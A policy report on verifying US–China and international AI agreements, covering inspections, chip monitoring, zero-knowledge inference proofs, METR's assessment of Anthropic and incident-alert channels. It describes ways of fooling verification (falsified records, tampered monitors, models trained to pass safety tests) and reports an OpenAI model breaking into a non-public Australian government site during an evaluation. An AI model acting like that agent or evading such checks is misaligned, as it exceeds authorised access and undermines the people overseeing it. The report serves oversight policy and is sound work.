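Inspectors can count the chips in a data center, see how they are connected and check whether the power supply matches the declaration. They can also ask the developer to repeat a short part of a training run from saved records, to see whether it produces the reported result. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that this kind of access can often make up for technical tools that nobody has built yet. An agreement could therefore begin with inspectors and replace some of them with these tools later.

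Visiting inspectors see only what is in the building at the time. A developer could move work elsewhere before they arrive, or prepare false records that still pass a partial rerun. Baker and colleagues list detecting such records as an open research problem. Permanent inspectors would make it harder to move work, but they would see much more of the company's business than inspectors who visit chemical plants do.

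### Monitoring built into chips and networks

Devices could watch a data center continuously. Baker and colleagues describe three kinds:

- security features inside the chips, which log what the chips do;
- network taps, which read the data passing between chips;
- sensors outside the chips, such as power meters, which show whether the site did more work than it declared.

Features inside the chips would give the clearest view, but each country would have to trust the company that designed them. China is unlikely to accept a log from an American chip as proof that America is complying, and the United States would have the same doubts about a Huawei chip. Engineers from both countries could examine a network tap or power meter together, and could add some versions of these devices to existing data centers. A cheater could tamper with any of these devices or feed them false data.

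The hardware mechanisms a treaty would need most are not ready. Ansari rates 20 mechanisms and finds that these are the least mature. Chips that count their own operations, for example, might take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread, which would be between mid-2032 and the end of 2034 if work began in January 2027. The H100 already has operation counters, but its designers meant them for debugging, so a determined owner could probably manipulate them.

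Ansari argues that these devices do not have to be impossible to break into as long as they show that someone has tried. That standard is much easier to meet, and nuclear inspectors already use seals in this way. But the agreement would have to say what happens when inspectors find a broken seal and the owner calls it an accident.

### Shared model tests

Tests can show what a particular model can do, which counting chips cannot. Britain's AI Security Institute tests leading models before release and plans to publish details of new international technical standards, according to a minister's answer in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026). Two countries that used the same tests under the same conditions could compare their results.

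A developer could cheat by submitting a weaker model than the one it uses. Anthropic and several academic partners have built a prototype, FlashProve, that could help with this. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes how a developer first commits to one model and then produces a cryptographic proof that this model wrote a particular reply. The proof is "zero-knowledge", meaning it can establish the claim without revealing the secret information behind it. The paper suggests that such proofs could help verify limits on the pace of AI development.

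Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that checking a proof for a reply of about a thousand tokens, or several hundred words, takes 17 seconds. Producing the proof takes 72 to 94 times as much chip time as running the model normally. Proving every reply would be far too expensive, but proving one in a thousand would add only 7% to 9% to the developer's computing bill. The proof would not show how the developer trained the model, or whether the developer had a more powerful one in another building.

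The larger difficulty is deciding what a test result means. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is premature to talk of "verifying" commitments, because companies do not make standardized safety claims that an outsider could prove or disprove. Training may also have taught a model to do well on a safety test without making it safer. Cotra's objection applies much less to a limit on computation, because two governments could agree that a training run used fewer than 10^26 operations even if they disagreed about whether the model is safe.

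### Whistleblowers and intelligence

An employee can reveal a secret site, or a plan to deceive inspectors, before any device could detect it. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs relatively simple and ready to use. Their effectiveness depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are, and a government can frighten its citizens into silence. An engineer who told international inspectors about a secret American training run might also be prosecuted under US law for disclosing trade secrets or classified information, so Congress would have to create an explicit exception.

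Intelligence agencies can look for undeclared sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program that searches satellite images for data centers. It found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s, and missed all four smaller ones. A site above 10 megawatts usually has large water-cooled equipment that looks odd on a small building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips can fit in a 12-meter shipping container.

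If a government is actively hiding its chips, even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents might escape detection. These are rough figures from public research, and intelligence agencies can probably find smaller sites. But an agency that finds a hidden site may be unwilling to show its evidence, because that could expose an informant or a method.

Each method needs a different power at home:

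| Method | Readiness | Power the domestic body needs |
|---|---|---|
| **Registers** | Feasible now for new chips; patchy for chips already sold | Make manufacturers, sellers and owners report where chips are and when they change hands |
| **Training reports** | Feasible now, but mostly self-reported | Require reports before and after a run, and obtain cloud and power records |
| **Inspections** | Feasible now where governments allow them | Enter sites with foreign inspectors and order companies to preserve evidence |
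| **Built-in monitoring** | Power meters exist; secure versions of most devices need more research | Order companies to install devices that both countries have approved |
| **Shared tests** | Already in use between allies, with unsettled methods | Demand access to models and share the results |
| **Whistleblowers** | Feasible now | Receive confidential reports and protect the people who make them |
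| **Intelligence** | In use; weaker for small or hidden sites | Receive classified leads and use its inspection powers to follow them up at home |

### MIRI's draft agreement

The strictest proposal comes from MIRI, the research group that replied to the senators' framework in 2024. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would stop dangerous advances in AI capabilities but keep access to today's safe applications. Verification is central to the plan because the members would not trust each other.

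According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, the draft would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the usual threshold in American bills, and monitor those above 10^22. It would also prohibit further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 operations. It would monitor clusters with the capacity of 16 or more H100s. Owners would have to move their chips into monitored facilities and switch them off if inspectors could not establish what the chips were doing.

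The monitoring limit is well below what a developer would need to break the ban quickly. At 40% use, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to perform 10^22 operations and almost five years to reach the banned 10^24. But 100 H100s hidden in a container could reach 10^24 in 289 days, and satellites would probably not detect them. The agreement would therefore depend mainly on tracking chips and on people willing to report violations. It would also prohibit some research, which is even harder to detect because much of it needs few chips or none.

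Two other proposals in the comparison would prohibit runs above 10^27 operations. At the speeds assumed here, a hidden site with 10,000 H100s would need about 7.9 years to break that limit with one run, so it would be far easier to police with existing methods than MIRI's limit. MIRI's lower limit would leave more margin as better algorithms keep reducing the computation a dangerous model needs. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

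### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In the autumn of 2026, METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, got an unusually close look at Anthropic, a leading developer, to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Countries might need to answer the same question under an agreement on the pace of AI development.

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees working at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training computation, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free for the work.

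METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

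The access gave the evaluators information that the public lacked. In August, Anthropic's public report said that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Someone with only the public report would have had much less reason to suspect this.

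However, readers cannot check most of the assessment's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to say that material was redacted and whether its findings depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgment of it.

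A committee of the British House of Commons asked for the full report on November 27. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused for Anthropic on December 4 and accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that a good reason not to publish the material did not justify withholding it from a committee that would read it in confidence, and asked for a copy by December 11. In the United States, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, endorsed a suggestion that Congress subpoena the company.

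White's letter also mentions that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants legislation to include a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves. A regulator enforcing that limit would probably need the kind of evidence Anthropic withheld. METR got its access because Anthropic agreed, so a federal body would need a legal right to the same records. Even then, a company that will not show these records to a committee in an allied country is unlikely to show them willingly to Chinese inspectors.

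### Proof without giving away secrets

Anthropic's reason for secrecy has some merit, because publishing a faster way to train models could intensify the race that an agreement is supposed to slow. Attackers can also target outside checkers. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole a key to its account for public AI models in March and probed its systems in May, though METR believes they obtained no sensitive information. A body that held the secrets of every leading developer would attract more capable attackers.

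Showing different people different amounts of the evidence could reduce the problem. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes giving evaluators "employee-like access" and letting them publish their conclusions. A federal body could do the same with its own cleared staff, then give a foreign partner the conclusions and a list of the evidence it had withheld. This could work between the United States and Britain, which already share test results, but it would not satisfy a rival that suspects the US government of helping American companies cheat.

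Baker and colleagues propose that rival countries instead use small computing clusters that both help to secure and neither controls alone. A developer would load its confidential records onto a cluster, which would run an agreed check and give inspectors only the result, such as whether a training run stayed below 10^26 operations. Engineers would still have to build the clusters and let hostile experts try to break into them.

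A simpler step, available now, is for the developer to give the other country a digital fingerprint of its records when a training run ends. The fingerprint is a short code that reveals almost nothing about the records' contents. If a dispute arose later, inspectors could compare the records with the fingerprint to see whether anyone had changed them. The fingerprint would not show that the records were accurate to begin with, so inspectors would still need to check a sample against power use or a partial rerun of the training.

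Negotiators can also choose limits that require fewer secrets to verify. Inspectors can check a cap on training computation if they know how many chips a developer used and for how long, without learning how it designed the model. Checking how quickly AI is accelerating research requires unreleased test scores, staffing figures and details of experiments, which are among a company's most sensitive information. A first agreement between rivals would be much easier to verify if it limited computation, even though computation is an imperfect measure of danger.

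## Existing talks between governments and the order of steps

The United States and China have agreed to discuss AI regularly and to warn each other of serious incidents, but they have not announced any talks on limiting the computation used to train AI. The United States also works with allies through a network of testing institutes, and Britain wants the G20 countries to agree on AI principles in 2027. An oversight body would have a role in all of these efforts, but different US offices handle them now, and nobody has said publicly which office would send China a warning.

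### The US–China dialogue

American and Chinese officials held their first official meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls it a mismatch because the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China seemed to treat the talks as part of stabilizing the overall relationship, much like earlier climate talks. The White House National Security Council and the State Department, which led the US side, treated them as specialized work on technology and security.

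The two governments then held no official AI talks for more than two years. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to resume them (Xiao, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). This time the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, leads the American side, according to *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026). On September 20 he proposed an incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York. Export controls on chips were not part of the discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

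Xi visited Washington later that week, and both governments published the results. The seventh item in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) sets up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both governments' texts, which are almost identical except that the White House uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese text has "AI". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, both sides had agreed to use its term. A Chinese official who took "super intelligence" to mean only systems smarter than people could therefore report far fewer incidents.

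The two countries plan a separate memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries, according to *China and the US agree* (Wu, 2026). If an AI agent got into a military network, either channel might apply, so the governments should decide beforehand which one to use.

On November 10, Bessent said he also expected the dialogue to cover how to test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Treasury would need testers from CAISI or a new oversight body for that conversation. They would have to be careful about what they shared, because a detailed test for bioweapons skills can also serve as a list of what a weapon maker needs to know.

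### Two accounts of Shenzhen

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military uses of AI, but he described the agreement in two ways. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, he first says that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and later that no "major military operation" should start without a human. A drone that chose its own target during a battle would violate the first version but perhaps not the second.

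The Chinese account contains neither version. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi saying that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". His statement is broader than Bessent's version because it also covers civilian AI, but the article presents it as Xi's view, not a joint decision, and does not mention military AI.

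BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) described the outcome differently again, and said the presidents had discussed superintelligence without defining it. On the same day, Trump rejected global regulation of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) pointed out that neither government has explained how the military understanding would work. Voice of America found no mention of that understanding in any written statement from the talks.

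The November 2024 meeting in Lima is a better precedent. Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed there that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That promise was much narrower, but it appeared in both governments' written accounts. The Shenzhen promise is too vague for an oversight body to carry out, and developers could not tell from it what they may sell to the military.

The meeting did show that the talks can continue despite a dispute over chips. Three days earlier, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those it rents in other countries. Xi still called for cooperation on AI safety. But neither Xinhua's account nor the Reuters story mentions the incident channel, so it is unclear whether anyone has set it up.

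### A notice to Australia

The usual model for the channel is the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in the State Department. Al-Sayed (2026) explains in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* that the center grew out of a 1987 agreement with the Soviet Union. It exchanges short, fixed-format messages with its Russian counterpart day and night, mostly about arms control agreements. To write such a format for AI, both governments would have to decide in advance what they would report.

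The model has a serious limitation, which Al-Sayed also describes. A government knows when it plans to launch a missile, but it may not know what a private company's AI agent has recently done, as a breach in Australia shows.

In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, an Australian government website with figures on public health insurance. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed any individual patient's records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*. The Australian government did not hear about the breach until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", Information Age reported.

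Australia waited between nine and seventeen weeks, depending on the exact dates. No federal AI statute required OpenAI to tell the US government, so American officials had nothing to pass on. The July FRONTIER text makes loss of control a reportable incident, but even that might not have helped, because OpenAI could have argued that it still controlled an agent it could switch off. An agreement on notices therefore needs a clearer trigger, such as any unauthorized entry by a model into a foreign government's systems or critical infrastructure, whether or not it does damage.

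With that trigger in law, the notice might have gone like this:

| Time since the developer found the breach | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| **At once** | OpenAI | Stops the agent and preserves its logs and the exact version of the model |
| **Within 24 hours** | OpenAI | Reports to the oversight body's duty officer |
| **Within 30 hours** | Oversight body | Tells Australia's cyber agency which system the agent entered, when, what it reached and whether it has stopped, and names an engineer to call |
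| **Within 72 hours** | Oversight body | Sends the relevant logs and describes the weakness the agent used, so that Australia can fix it |
| **Within 30 days** | Both governments | Agree on a report and publish a summary |

The oversight body should write the notice because it can question the developer. For a close ally, it should also send the notice itself and copy the State Department, since sending it through another office would only add delay. OpenAI could call the Australians too, but the official notice is a safeguard in case the company puts off an embarrassing call.

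These deadlines start when the developer discovers the breach. A company that seldom read its agents' logs could meet all of them and still leave Australia uninformed for months, so the statute would also have to require developers to monitor their agents.

### The same notice to China

Thirty hours would be far too long if the agent had entered a Chinese power company's network. *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (Baptista and Chen, 2026) reports that an AI system that interfered with nuclear command or launched a military cyber operation could leave either government only minutes to judge whether the other had attacked it. In such a case, the developer should call the duty officer immediately. Before anyone has investigated, the officer should be able to send a one-line warning that an American company's AI may be active in the network and that the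 US government did not direct it.

China might not believe the second half of that message, because "our AI got loose" would also be a convenient excuse for spying. The developer's logs could support that claim, especially if the developer had recorded a digital fingerprint of them at the time. The United States would have the same doubts about a Chinese notice.

The State Department's risk reduction center would be the best sender for notices to China because it already has secure equipment and people on duty at night. It has handled cyber incidents with Russia since 2013, and the Obama administration used it in October 2016 to warn Moscow against interfering in the election. The oversight body would still have to supply the facts. The Treasury can negotiate the arrangement, but it has no obvious reason to run an emergency line.

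Public statements do not specify who would staff the channel, what counts as a reportable incident or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes. The channel also works only if China answers, and in February 2023 its defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) therefore emphasizes building a habit of talking before a crisis. Monthly test messages and one joint exercise a year would be an easy way to start.

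### Britain, the testing institutes and a possible new body

Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced on November 30 that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact". According to the Prime Minister's Office, it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes the United States, China, Australia and the European Union, so it would be a good place to agree on a single form for incident notices. But it works by consensus, and its declarations are not binding. In September its members endorsed the Carolina Principles, which advise against new AI regulators. If existing agencies lack the power to carry out independent checks of frontier models, a compact that calls for such checks would be hard to reconcile with that advice.

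The testing institutes do more technical work. Ten members founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not a founding member. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the United Kingdom became its coordinator.

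In the network's first joint exercise, American, British and Singaporean experts led tests of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, made-up answers and performance in several languages. They found that small differences in how a laboratory sets up a test can change the score. Later exercises covered more languages and then AI agents, including how they handle sensitive information and their cybersecurity skills. This work is slow, but no government can safely accept another's test in place of its own until both get similar results from the same model.

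In a September 2024 statement from Venice, a group of scientists including Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao called for a permanent international body to bring together national AI safety authorities. The body would ensure that countries adopted a minimum set of measures, including model registration and "tripwires", meaning danger signs that trigger action. The proposal assumes that each country has an AI safety authority. CAISI could represent the United States, but it could not promise that American developers would register their models.

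| Channel | US office that handles it now | What an oversight body would add |
|---|---|---|
| **US–China dialogue** | Treasury Department | Testers, and definitions that engineers on both sides can use |
| **US–China incident channel** | Treasury negotiated it; no operator announced | Verified facts from developers, available day and night |
| **Manchester Compact** | None announced; the Commerce secretary and the White House science adviser co-hosted the talks on the Carolina Principles | Evidence that American developers follow whatever the G20 agrees |
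| **Network of testing institutes** | CAISI | Legal access to models and permission to share results |
| **A new international body** | State Department, by default | A national authority to represent the country |

The Super Intelligence Force could coordinate these offices for now, but a foreign government would still have to contact a different office for each subject.

### The case for domestic rules first

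Gladstone AI, a small American company, set out this order in *Defense in Depth* (2024), an action plan that the State Department commissioned but did not adopt as policy. After interviewing more than 200 people, the company recommended starting with interim safeguards and tighter control of chips, followed by government preparedness and safety research. Congress would then create a regulator with licensing powers. In the last of the plan's five parts, countries would write the safeguards into international law, set up an international AI agency and control the chip supply chain together.

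The best argument for this order is that a government cannot offer what it does not control. The United States could sign an incident agreement with Australia and still learn of the next breach three months late. Al-Sayed concludes that a risk reduction center for AI would be pointless without regulation of the companies. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that if no agency can test models, set thresholds and follow up, approval from the two leaders will produce "a channel rather than a process".

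Domestic rules can also create support for an international agreement. In 1978, the United States banned most aerosol sprays that used chlorofluorocarbons, which damage the ozone layer. In 1986, American producers endorsed international limits because they feared further domestic rules that foreign competitors would escape. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol a year later. The comparison with AI has limits, since no country expected to gain a military advantage from aerosol sprays.

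Britain seems to prefer the opposite order. Business Quarter reported that Burnham had indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill. This order makes more sense for Britain, which has to influence models built mostly abroad, than for the United States, where most of the leading developers are.

### The case for a deal first, or for conditional limits

*US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that Bessent said in September that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race. Someone who believes this can still worry about extreme risk, but argue that an American limit would leave the most dangerous models in the hands of a government that had accepted no limit, and that the United States would have given up its best bargaining chip without getting anything in return.

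The history of nuclear testing partly supports this argument. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958 without a treaty. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and exploded the largest bomb in history the next month. The informal pause had lasted almost three years, but it gave the Americans no inspections and little warning that tests would resume.

However, the cost of a domestic rule depends on what it slows down. Suppose American developers are eight months ahead. A 30-day review before each release would put the public models 30 days behind where they would have been, and the gap would stay at 30 days because the developers could keep training. A limit on the pace of development works differently. If American developers progressed at a fraction *s* of the Chinese speed, their lead after *t* months would be

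8 − (1 − *s*) × *t*

At half speed, the United States would lose its lead in 16 months. The objection is therefore strong against a strict limit on pace that only the United States adopts, but weak against incident reports and pre-release tests. It hardly applies to security standards, which would help protect that lead by making models harder to steal. A reciprocity clause could make a limit on pace depend on what other countries do.

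### The case against any agreement on extreme risk

Skeptics can point to the Biological Weapons Convention. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and then secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history, which employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments suspected a program but did not understand its scale until a senior scientist defected in 1989. A better training algorithm is easier to hide than a biological weapons plant, and the reward for cheating could be larger. A country that kept an AI agreement while another cheated would weaken itself and might not find out in time.

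An agreement could also be unwise even if both sides kept it. China might ask for looser chip controls in return for signing. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind, so a long pause could give them time to catch up. Inspectors with access to every large data center would have great power over an important technology, and governments could use safety limits to protect favored companies or to keep AI from their critics.

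These are good reasons to reject a comprehensive treaty that relies on trust. But the biological weapons convention had no inspectors, and later agreements with the Soviet Union that allowed inspections worked much better. The same reasons are also much weaker as objections to incident notices. If an American AI agent accidentally breaks into a Chinese power grid, the United States will want China to know it was an accident, whatever it thinks of the Chinese government.

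### What China did in 2026

Chinese policy in 2026 gives some support to each position. China's economic planning agency said in November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, ifeng reported. That month, an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Xiao, the deputy director of a security center at Tsinghua University, wrote in September that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition.

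China also has some of the domestic oversight that the United States lacks. Since 2023, companies there have had to pass a security assessment and register with the government before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. The assessments deal largely with political and other prohibited content, but the government could use the same process to hold back a chatbot that might help someone make bioweapons.

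Other evidence suggests that China intends to compete hard. Asia Times reported that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July. Chinese commentators quoted by the outlet said that the Trump administration had asked for talks because it feared China was gaining an advantage. They also expected further chip restrictions to push Chinese companies toward self-sufficiency. Bessent has reported few Chinese orders for Nvidia's H200 chip, which fits that expectation.

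None of these statements commits China to limiting a training run or a company's internal use of a model. They are evidence that China's leaders take the risk seriously, but weaker evidence that they would accept inspectors.

### What would settle the order

The disagreement depends partly on which danger people fear most. If an American model escaped its developer's control or helped a terrorist, Americans could die whether or not China had regulated its own companies, so domestic rules would be worth having on their own. If the greater danger is a Chinese government with far more powerful AI than anyone else, slowing only American development could make matters worse. Both dangers are plausible, which favors adopting the rules that cause little delay now and attaching conditions to those that would cause longer delays.

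New evidence could change this assessment. The larger the American lead, the safer a temporary one-sided limit would be. A Chinese law that covered training and internal use, with enforced penalties, would make a deal on pace more realistic. So would a successful trial of verification methods at one data center in each country. If China ignored an American incident notice or sent a false one, the skeptics would have a much stronger case.

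The simplest test could come in mid-December, when Trump and Xi plan to hold their fourth meeting of the year at the G20 summit in Miami. If both governments then publish the same definition of a reportable incident and name the offices that will answer the line, they will show that they can at least agree on a text.
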